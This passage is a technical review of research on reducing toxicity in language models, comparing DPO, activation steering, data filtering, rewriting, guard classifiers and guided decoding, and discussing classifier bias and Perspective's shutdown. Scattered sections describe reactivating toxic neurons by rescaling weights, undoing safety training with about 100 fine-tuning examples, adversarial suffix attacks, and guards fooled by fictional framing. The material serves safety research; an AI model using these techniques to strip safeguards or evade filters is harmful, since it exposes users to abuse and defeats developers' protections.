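On the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights had hardly changed. The toxic neurons' output patterns had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals, but the neurons were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the region where those neurons respond.

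Lee and colleagues then took seven toxic neurons, out of the model's 98,304, and multiplied by ten the weights with which these neurons read the residual stream. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. DPO had left the mechanism for producing abuse in place, and anyone with the weights could reactivate it. This doesn't prove that DPO worked mainly by making those neurons less active, because neurons that respond ten times as strongly might produce abuse whatever else DPO had changed.

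### A more distributed effect in larger models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have produced most of DPO's effect. It produced 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3.1 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma.

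DPO made small changes to neurons throughout each model. Afterwards, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less in the toxic direction and most of the rest contributed more, with a net reduction in toxicity. When Yang and colleagues set all the neurons that now contributed less to their post-DPO activations, they reproduced about 85 per cent of DPO's effect in Llama and 94 per cent in Gemma, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. But these were more than half of all neurons, and the researchers had selected them because they had moved away from toxicity. The result shows that the effect is widely distributed, but does not explain much about how the neurons work together.

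*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) examined the layers of Pythia-1B, another small base model, on prompts where it was about to write a toxic word. Toxic words started to become likely at about layer 10 both with and without DPO. The two versions differed only in the last three layers, where DPO lowered the average probability of those words from 0.16 to 0.13.

All these models are base models with at most 8 billion parameters. The experiments of Lee and Yang used DPO only to reduce toxicity, whereas a commercial chatbot goes through several rounds of training with many aims, so the details may differ in current chatbots. But the broader finding that preference training leaves harmful capacities in place has some support from a fully trained chatbot. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still make the chatbot version of OLMo-3-7B more evil and impolite using directions from its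 base model.

### Steering and DPO on the same models

In their experiments on DPO's mechanism, Lee and colleagues also compared DPO with steering in GPT-2 medium. They subtracted the probe's direction at the last layer and chose a strength that gave about the same perplexity as DPO. Toxicity fell to 0.245 with steering and 0.208 with DPO.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their four models and added a method of their own, which changes the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each. It lowers a positive activation if the neuron's pattern points towards toxicity and raises it if the pattern points away, and does the reverse for negative activations. Each table cell gives the mean Detoxify score on the challenging prompts, followed by the perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is converted from the logarithms in the paper.

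| Version | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 / 21.8 | 0.488 / 100 | 0.507 / 5.8 | 0.496 / 7.0 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 / 24.3 | 0.260 / 250 | 0.350 / 9.3 | 0.335 / 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.210 / 23.3 | 0.245 / 172 | 0.191 / 7.5 | 0.241 / 14.7 |
| Small changes to 55% of neurons | 0.203 / 21.8 | 0.216 / 96 | 0.125 / 5.9 | 0.241 / 7.1 |

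DPO beat ordinary steering on both measures in every model, but it more than doubled Llama's perplexity. The small changes to many neurons matched or beat DPO on toxicity and barely raised perplexity. However, the resulting text overlapped 6 to 11 per cent less with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences than DPO's did. Yang and colleagues highlighted the settings that competed best with DPO, which may make their method look better than it is. Gemma's figures may reflect a problem with the test, because its perplexity before any change was 100, about seven times what other researchers measured for the same model.

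Steering reduced toxicity more than DPO in an experiment with a different kind of preference data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo-1B on filtered web text and then tried several ways to make it less toxic. DPO lowered the average Perspective score from 31.2 to 29.7 out of 100 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 41.4 to 38.9 on ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups. Weak steering of 30 attention heads lowered the scores to 24.8 and 36.3, and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text less than DPO did.

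This is probably because DPO here used UltraFeedback, a general collection of better and worse answers, whereas Lee and Yang used pairs that contrasted toxic text with civil text. The choice of pairs seems to matter at least as much as the choice between DPO and steering. These experiments also steered at constant strength, so they may understate how well the gated methods can work.

### Cost, breadth and durability

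Interventions on traits can need much less data than preference training, as the comparison of ProFS with DPO showed. Yang and colleagues replaced their probe with the average embedding of five swearwords minus that of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". Editing 60 per cent of neurons this way gave toxicity scores within 0.03 of DPO's in all four models, though the Llama model's perplexity rose to about 10.

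Preference training is broader than steering. A person comparing two answers can weigh politeness, accuracy and usefulness at once, while a steering direction captures only the differences between its contrasting examples. The Olmo experiment suggests that this breadth can make toxicity a minor part of what the model learns from preference training.

Prompts and steering are easy to reverse, but undoing DPO means restoring a saved copy of the weights, unless the developer keeps the change in a separate LoRA adapter. Filtering is the hardest to revise, because changing the filter requires pretraining again. Each of the small Olmo models took up to 12 hours to pretrain on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and current models require far more computation.

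Later fine-tuning can also undo preference training. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which as few as 100 examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. In a related case, GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. Later fine-tuning can't delete a steering direction, because the direction isn't stored in the weights, but it can change the activations that the direction acts on. The base-model directions in OLMo-3-7B still worked after chatbot training, but that experiment only used them to strengthen traits.

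DPO also gave little protection against deliberate attacks in a small test by Coalson and colleagues. They took 100 prompts with highly toxic continuations and used a program to search for extra text that would make Pythia-410M write something toxic. The attack succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, with or without DPO.

### Removing toxic text before training

If preference training leaves toxic capacities in place, it might be better to keep the model from learning them. Data filtering attempts this by deleting training documents that contain listed words or that a classifier scores as toxic. Coalson and colleagues tested both kinds of filter by training small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, replacing the deleted documents with clean text. For comparison, they also applied DPO to the models trained on unfiltered text.

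| Training | Pythia-1B: expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Llama-3.2-1B: expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.585 | 18.7 | 0.584 | 17.8 |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 18.5 | 0.440 | 17.8 |
| Classifier filter | 0.375 | 18.6 | 0.371 | 17.7 |
| Unfiltered, then DPO | 0.437 | 19.1 | 0.481 | 18.0 |
| Penalty on toxic tokens | 0.118 | 22.2 | 0.127 | 23.0 |

The classifier filter reduced toxicity more than DPO did, without raising perplexity. But the filter used Detoxify, which also scored the results, so this is close to a best case for filtering. When Coalson and colleagues rescored Pythia-1B with a classifier for subtler toxicity, the two methods were nearly equal (0.404 for the filter and 0.401 for DPO). Also in Pythia-1B, the filter did better than DPO on toxic prompts (0.500 against 0.660) but worse on harmless ones (0.250 against 0.215).

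Even the classifier filter left a lot of toxicity. More than a third of prompts still drew at least one toxic continuation from each model within 25 tries. Coalson and colleagues think that models still learn from the toxic text that a filter misses, so their own method, IF-Guide, trains against such text. It estimates how much each training token makes toxic continuations more likely, then selects up to 2 per cent of all tokens for a penalty:

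Loss = −Σ ln p(ordinary tokens) + λ · Σ ln p(selected tokens)

The first sum rewards correct predictions of ordinary text, while the second makes the selected tokens less likely. This brought by far the largest reduction in toxicity in the table, but it raised perplexity by 19 per cent in Pythia-1B and 29 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. When the method was used to fine-tune models that had already been trained, perplexity rose by at most 0.5 per cent, and toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 4.9.

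The penalty also changed how Pythia-1B responded to steering. Coalson and colleagues computed the new model's toxicity direction as the difference of means between toxic and non-toxic prompts. Subtracting this direction raised expected maximum toxicity to 1.0, the highest possible value. The model had apparently learned to suppress abuse in response to toxic prompts, and steering removed the suppression. A developer who combines training and steering should therefore check that subtracting the direction still reduces toxicity.

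Filtering can harm a model in ways that perplexity doesn't show. Li, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small training sets, separated the effect of toxic text from the effect of having less text. It reports that removing the toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4 per cent of the total, significantly reduced social bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less. Performance therefore fell mainly because the models had less text, while bias fell mainly because the text removed was toxic. The experiment did not measure toxic output.

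### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a toxic passage while keeping the information. In the BabyLM experiment, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the toxic sentences. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a more elaborate method. They instructed Qwen2.5-3B to rewrite hateful sentences while a smaller model, fine-tuned on hate speech, ran alongside it. At each step, the method picks out tokens that the hateful model considers much more likely than the rewriting model does, and lowers their scores:

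New score = original score − α · |score from the hateful model|

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the two models' predictions diverge. The program generates several versions of the sentence at different temperatures and chooses one, giving equal weight to a low Detoxify score and similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four older models on the rewritten sentences and tested them with prompts from ToxiGen. The share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation within 25 tries fell from 54 to 18 per cent in GPT2-XL, from 59 to 16 in LLaMA2-7B, from 79 to 16 in OPT-6.7B and from 59 to 13 in Falcon-7B. (The abstract gives a fall from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, but 0.42 is the best earlier method's score, not the original model's.) When Qwen rewrote the sentences from instructions alone, without the hateful model or the choice among versions, GPT2-XL's share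 fell only to 48 per cent.

Reducing toxicity also lowered the variety of word pairs in the models' output by 40 to 51 per cent, raised perplexity in all four models, and lowered MMLU scores by 1 to 4 points. Detoxify was used both to select the rewritten sentences and to score the final models.

Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean data before pretraining, but they only fine-tuned models already pretrained on ordinary web text. The models may have become less toxic because they were trained on polite text about the groups in the test, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pretraining on rewritten text would keep a model from learning to produce abuse.

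### Pretraining on more toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that a model may be easier to detoxify if it has seen more toxic text. When a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, some directions have to overlap. They measured the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

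The directions all have length 1, so the value runs from 0 to 1. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap strongly with directions for unrelated things, and steering would disturb those too. In a toy transformer with 12 concepts and a 4-dimensional residual stream, rare concepts were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement.

They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of filtered web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5, with two training runs for each share. General ability hardly changed. In a comparison with equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU scores stayed between 31.2 and 32.8 per cent, though guessing would score not far below that.

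Li, Chen and colleagues trained probes on every attention head of the models with 0 and 25 per cent 4chan text in their training data, to see whether toxicity had become easier to separate internally. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 4chan text, and more heads reached high accuracy. The average difference is small, but inference-time intervention steers only the most accurate heads, so a few very accurate ones could make a large difference. Probe accuracy is only indirect evidence about entanglement, which they measured directly only in the toy model.

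Steering worked best with 10 per cent 4chan text. The table gives average Perspective scores out of 100, followed by the loss on ordinary web text. A 0.05 rise in loss means a rise of about 5 per cent in perplexity.

| Pretraining data | Intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
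| | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model on both RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, and its loss was only slightly higher. The paper claims that this setting beats every baseline, but strong steering of the model without 4chan text scored much lower on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3 against 20.1), at a higher loss. It is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other scored nearly the same on RealToxicityPrompts, but the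 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen. The benefit of training on 4chan text is therefore clear with weak steering, but with stronger steering it depends on the test.

The toxic data also helped DPO. With the same general preference data, DPO lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0 in the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text, compared with 29.7 in the model trained without it. Supervised fine-tuning benefited much less, scoring 25.8 with the 4chan text and 28.0 without it. Since DPO doesn't use a steering direction, the benefit may not be limited to steering.

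### Whether to filter

The case for filtering is strongest when a developer can't be sure that later protections will stay in place. Anyone who downloads the weights of the 4chan model can run it without steering, which raises its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 31.2 to 46.1. Steering can also fail on individual prompts, and further fine-tuning can weaken DPO. A company that keeps its weights private and controls every step of training has less reason to worry about the base model's behaviour.

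The Olmo experiment is weak evidence about what such a company should do with a large model. It can't show whether the amount of toxic text or its share of the data matters more, because the two increased together. When 4chan made up 10 per cent of the data, the model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens from it. That would be only about 0.015 per cent of the 13 trillion tokens Apertus-8B had been trained on by one of its later checkpoints, and an imperfect filter could easily leave that much toxic text behind. If the amount matters more than the share, large models may already be trained on enough toxic text.

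A larger model also has more dimensions, so it may represent toxicity separately without extra examples. Moskvoretskii and colleagues see the early appearance of trait directions in OLMo-3-7B as a reason to filter the data, while Li, Chen and colleagues would strengthen the model's representation of toxicity so that toxicity is easier to suppress later. To decide between these approaches, a developer would need to pretrain larger models with and without the toxic text, apply the same later training to each, and measure toxicity before and after someone tries to remove the protections.

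## Filtering or guiding the output, and the errors of toxicity classifiers

Data filtering and preference training change what a model tends to write. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and either check each answer before the user sees it or adjust the odds of the next tokens while the model writes. Both methods usually depend on a toxicity classifier or something similar. Researchers use the same kind of classifier to measure most detoxification results, so its errors also affect the evidence about trait-level interventions.

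### From a score to an action

An output filter turns a score into a decision. A classifier estimates the probability that the answer y to a prompt x is unsafe, and the program acts if this probability reaches a threshold η. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the rule as:

Flag the answer if p(unsafe | x, y) ≥ η

Lowering η catches more toxic answers but also flags more harmless ones. The simplest action is to block a flagged answer and show a standard apology. The program can instead discard the answer and sample another, or ask a model to rewrite it, which may keep the useful content but can change its meaning.

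Sampling again lets more toxic text through than blocking does. Suppose a hostile prompt draws a toxic answer half the time, and the filter passes 10 per cent of toxic answers and 98 per cent of harmless ones. If the program blocks flagged answers, the user sees a toxic answer 5 per cent of the time. If it keeps sampling until an answer passes, the figure is

0.5 · 0.10 / (0.5 · 0.10 + 0.5 · 0.98) ≈ 0.093

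or about 9 per cent, because every new attempt is another chance for a toxic answer to slip through. A trait intervention that halved the share of toxic attempts would lower this to about 3 per cent.

### Checking text while it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks only complete answers must either hold the text back until the end or let the user read it before it is checked. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls this approach full detection and contrasts it with partial detection, which judges unfinished text. An ordinary classifier would have to reprocess the earlier text at every step, so the paper presents a monitor that takes in only the newest token each time. The monitor was trained on 29,000 prompt-answer pairs with labels for individual tokens.

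Frequent checks increase false alarms, since one mistake can stop a harmless answer. If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless text and the errors are independent, 16 checks will stop 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent, of harmless answers. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a rule from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream that counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe judgments in a row. With independent errors, this would cut the 15 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because a misleading phrase is likely to cause errors at several neighbouring tokens.

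Yu and colleagues check the text in short chunks that end at punctuation marks. A buffer holds each chunk until their guard, a model with 4 billion parameters called SentGuard, approves it. Meanwhile, the main model writes the next chunk. They compared SentGuard with other guards on five test sets, and the table shows the averages.

| Guard | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences (%) | Safe answers flagged at any point (%) |
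|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5 | 7.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, whole-answer version | 77.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, streaming version | 69.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions only | 66.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 58.1 | 11.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours SentGuard, because one of the five test sets comes from the same collection as its training data and several of the other guards are designed for complete answers. "Unsafe" covers many kinds of harm here, so the figures don't show how well any of these guards detects insults.

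Yu and colleagues also simulated the delay that checking adds to a 160-token answer split into 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, while pausing after every chunk added 576. With the buffer, the delay was 36 milliseconds at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, and 102.5 at 320. These figures seem to leave out the wait for the first chunk, which takes half a second at 20 tokens per second. SentGuard stopped unsafe answers after 5 to 27 per cent of the text, depending on the test set, which saved computing time.

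### How accurate current guard models are

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 existing guard models. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and versions of both with their refusals suppressed wrote the test set's 5,000 answers to English and Chinese prompts. Three larger models voted on each answer and labelled 45 per cent unsafe. Hate speech is one of nine categories of harm, which also include crime and privacy.

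The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

*RealGuard* (2026) tested some of the same guards on five other datasets. Its figures for existing guards are close to those from TRACE, though it is a less independent source because it also introduces a competing guard.

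| Guard | F1 on answers, TRACE (%) | F1 on answers, RealGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.1 | – |
| PolyGuard-8B | 84.2 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 81.5 | 79.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.4 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.0 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.9 | – |

A larger guard isn't necessarily better. Qwen3Guard-0.6B did much better than Llama Guard 4, which has 20 times as many parameters and so takes far more compute to run. But the ranking may slightly favour guards built on Qwen models, because one of the three models that voted on the TRACE labels was a Qwen model.

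Guards with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes. In *RealGuard*, both Llama Guards caught only about 53 per cent of unsafe answers. ShieldGemma instead flagged too many safe ones in TRACE. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on answers, caught 89.4 per cent of the unsafe ones but also flagged 14.8 per cent of the safe ones. *Exstill* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on harmless items of 17.8 to 29.2 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and 9.8 per cent for the guard it presents.

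The choice of test data can affect scores more than the choice of guard. Yu et al. and *RealGuard* both tested Llama Guard 4 on four datasets with the same names. Their F1 scores match on three, but on Safe-RLHF one paper reports 86.3 per cent and the other 43.7, presumably because they used different parts of the dataset.

Some errors depend on how the text is presented. In one TRACE example, gpt-oss-safeguard passed crude sexual material because it treated the comic, fictional framing as a sign that the text was harmless. A guard that makes this error could also miss abuse when a user asks for it as a joke or as dialogue in a story. In another TRACE example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

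### When toxic outputs are rare

Nearly half the answers in TRACE are unsafe, but toxic answers are much rarer in ordinary use, so a flag there is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1 per cent are toxic, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Now suppose a trait intervention halves the number of toxic outputs before filtering, and both of the filter's rates stay the same.

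| | Filter alone | Trait intervention, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs written | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic outputs blocked | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Toxic outputs missed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 19,800 | 19,900 |
| Toxic share of blocked outputs | 31% | 18% |

Even without the intervention, more than two thirds of the outputs the filter blocks are harmless. The intervention halves the number of toxic outputs that reach users, but the filter blocks slightly more harmless outputs because there are more of them. With fewer toxic outputs getting through, the developer could raise the filter's threshold. If the filter then caught 85 per cent of toxic outputs and flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones, it would miss 750 toxic outputs and block 9,950 harmless ones, fewer of each than with the original filter alone.

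The assumption that the filter's detection rate stays the same may be too optimistic. An intervention that mainly removed swearing would leave subtler abuse, which is harder to detect. If the filter caught only 80 per cent of the remaining 5,000 toxic outputs, it would miss 1,000, as many as it would miss without the intervention. A developer therefore needs to test the intervention and the filter together.

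At the rates Wu and colleagues found for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the filter would catch 8,940 of the 10,000 toxic outputs but block about 146,000 harmless ones, or about 16 for every toxic output caught. Everyday answers are probably easier to recognise as safe than those in TRACE, many of which respond to harmful requests, so a real service should block fewer harmless outputs, but it would have to measure how many on its own traffic.

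### Guided decoding

Guided decoding changes the probability of each next token, so it can steer the model away from an insult before the insult appears. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, runs the main model alongside two smaller ones. The "expert" is a model fine-tuned on non-toxic text, and the "anti-expert" is one fine-tuned on toxic text. Each model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

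p_new = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and α sets the strength. In terms of the three models' probabilities, this means that

p_new is proportional to p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

For example, suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is a complete" and only three continuations are possible. With α = 1, the probabilities are:

| Next word | Main model | Expert | Anti-expert | DExperts |
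|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| mystery | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| idiot | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The expert assigns "idiot" only a tenth of the probability that the anti-expert does, so the word becomes very unlikely in the output. Where the two small models assign the same probabilities, the main model's probabilities don't change. Like subtracting a task vector, DExperts uses a model trained on toxic text to identify what to avoid, but it doesn't change the main model's weights. Its drawbacks are that it runs three models at every token and that all three need the same vocabulary.

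Saglam and Kalogerias compared DExperts with other guided decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, using the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Like DExperts, GeDi uses a smaller auxiliary model, while RAD uses a reward model to score possible continuations and has a strength setting, β. They measured toxicity as the expected maximum over three continuations at a temperature of 0.1.

| Method | Toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
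|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 63.9 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6 | 7.21 |

DExperts had surprisingly little effect. The low temperature may be the reason, as it was for SASA. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran DExperts only at its default strength, but tried several strengths for RAD. The table therefore doesn't show how low DExperts could bring toxicity at RAD's perplexity.

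### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings at test time

TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, leaves decoding unchanged and adjusts the prompt's embeddings instead. Let X be the embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation they produce. At each step, the program adds N random disturbances Uᵢ to the embeddings, scaled by a small number μ, generates a continuation for each and scores it. It then estimates the direction in which toxicity rises and moves the other way:

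g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ ] · Uᵢ

X_new = X − η · g / ‖g‖

Here η is the step size. Suppose the original continuation scores 0.8, one disturbance raises the score to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.6. With μ = 0.1, the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2, so the step moves away from the first disturbance and twice as strongly towards the second. The program stops when the score falls below 0.5, or after ten steps. It also keeps the cosine similarity with the original embeddings at 0.2 or above. In the experiments, the adjusted embeddings always stayed closest to the original words, so the readable prompt did not change.

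The next table compares TIDE with RAD on the same prompts, using the RAD strength that gave the perplexity closest to TIDE's. The first three columns of figures give expected maximum toxicity followed by perplexity, and the last two give average time per prompt.

| Model | Unaltered | RAD | TIDE | RAD, seconds | TIDE, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.572 / 3.54 | 0.194 / 5.19 | 0.184 / 5.21 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
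| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 / 4.28 | 0.275 / 4.41 | 0.144 / 4.20 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.547 / 3.36 | 0.206 / 4.31 | 0.151 / 4.57 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 / 4.13 | 0.209 / 5.50 | 0.156 / 5.53 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

TIDE had lower toxicity in all four models, although the difference in Llama was small. It took between 2.5 and 9 times as long as RAD. Its median times were only 1.6 to 3.3 seconds, but a few very toxic prompts raised the averages. In Llama, each step needs 17 continuations and the average prompt took about three steps, so TIDE generated and scored more than 50 continuations of 20 tokens each for an average prompt. Answers of several hundred tokens would take much more computation.

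The published procedure also takes its first step before checking whether the prompt needs one, so it averaged one step per prompt on BOLD, whose prompts are mostly harmless. Checking the ordinary answer first would avoid most of these steps.

At a temperature of 1, the scores vary more between samples, so Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight continuations for every evaluation. With this averaging, TIDE reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 99 per cent to zero in GPT-2 Large, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. In Qwen3-4B, TIDE reduced the share from 64 per cent to zero, and perplexity rose only from 7.6 to 7.9.

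Each of these steps uses 72 continuations with eight disturbances. A much simpler method would be to sample 72 continuations from the unaltered model and return the least toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias did not include this in their comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from adjusting the embeddings and how much from running the classifier so many times.

### Dialect, identity terms and implicit hate

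All these methods are limited by their classifiers, which make some mistakes systematically. In Jigsaw's early tests of Perspective, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Many abusive comments mention minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in five commercial moderation services, using five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as slurs that groups have reclaimed and replies that argue against hate.

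The same services missed too much implicit hate, which uses coded messages instead of slurs, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. A filter can therefore block a gay user's description of his own life but allow a coded attack on him. An intervention tuned to lower such a classifier's scores might teach a model to avoid mentioning minorities or to express contempt in more polite language.

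Dialect causes similar errors. In their review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues report that it flags African American English disproportionately. Citing a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, they add that developers who filter training data with such a classifier remove more text in that dialect than in standard English, and more text by and about LGBTQIA+ people. The resulting model has less chance to learn how these groups write, and testing it with the same classifier won't show the loss.

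Scores also differ between languages. The review cites findings that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. A model could seem less toxic in Hindi only because the classifier doesn't recognise the abuse. Detoxify covers seven languages and Perspective covers eighteen, so Detoxify can't fully replace it. According to its documentation, Detoxify also scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

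Perspective also scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so a friendly joke gets the same score as an identically worded insult to a stranger. It scores only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but abuse after that point in a chatbot's longer answer would not affect the score.

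Some newer guard models let the developer supply a written definition of what to flag. This can help the guard account for context, but two developers using the same guard may then be measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing these instructions along with the results.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

Human readers can disagree with a classifier's toxic labels more often as a model becomes less toxic. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2021 that human raters often disagreed with high automatic toxicity scores after strong detoxification. The filter example helps explain this, because halving the number of toxic outputs reduced the share of flagged outputs that were toxic from 31 to 18 per cent, even though the classifier had not changed. If only 0.1 per cent of all outputs were toxic, that share would be about 4 per cent. A developer who keeps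 strengthening an intervention to remove the last high scores may therefore be removing mostly harmless text.

The size of the disagreement also depends on what people mean by toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Part of the error comes from using Perspective to measure incivility, which differs slightly from the toxicity it was designed to detect. Human labels are also imperfect, because annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect how they judge borderline cases. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether the bias against some dialects came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they read.

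Small human studies can still show whether a method's improvement is real. Raters confirmed the direction of AurA's and CausalDetox's effects, for example, though the CausalDetox study used only 60 outputs. Human ratings are most useful when raters don't know which method produced a text, and when some texts contain dialect, identity terms or counter-speech.

### Score drift and the end of Perspective

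Pozzobon and colleagues found that Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective lowered many toxicity scores, so newer results tend to look better than older ones. Jigsaw neither let users choose a fixed version nor published a full list of changes, so researchers often couldn't tell which version an earlier paper had used.

Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this problem by rescoring every method that they compared with TIDE, but nobody will be able to do that after Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

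Perspective's closure affects some papers more than others. If a paper used Perspective only for scoring, researchers can still run its steering method but can't check the published score. They won't be able to repeat the main TIDE experiments exactly, because those also used Perspective to guide the search for new embeddings. TIDE can work with another classifier, but it may then find different embeddings and produce different text.

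The archive that Hartmann and colleagues released will help only with texts it already covers. It contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts themselves, so researchers must get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Until Perspective closes, researchers can measure how far it disagrees with its replacement by scoring a sample of their models' outputs with both.

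Moving to another company's service could recreate the problem. OpenAI, for example, offers its moderation classifier under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it may change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers. Using a fixed version would make results repeatable but would not correct the classifier's biases.

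### Tuning and testing with the same classifier

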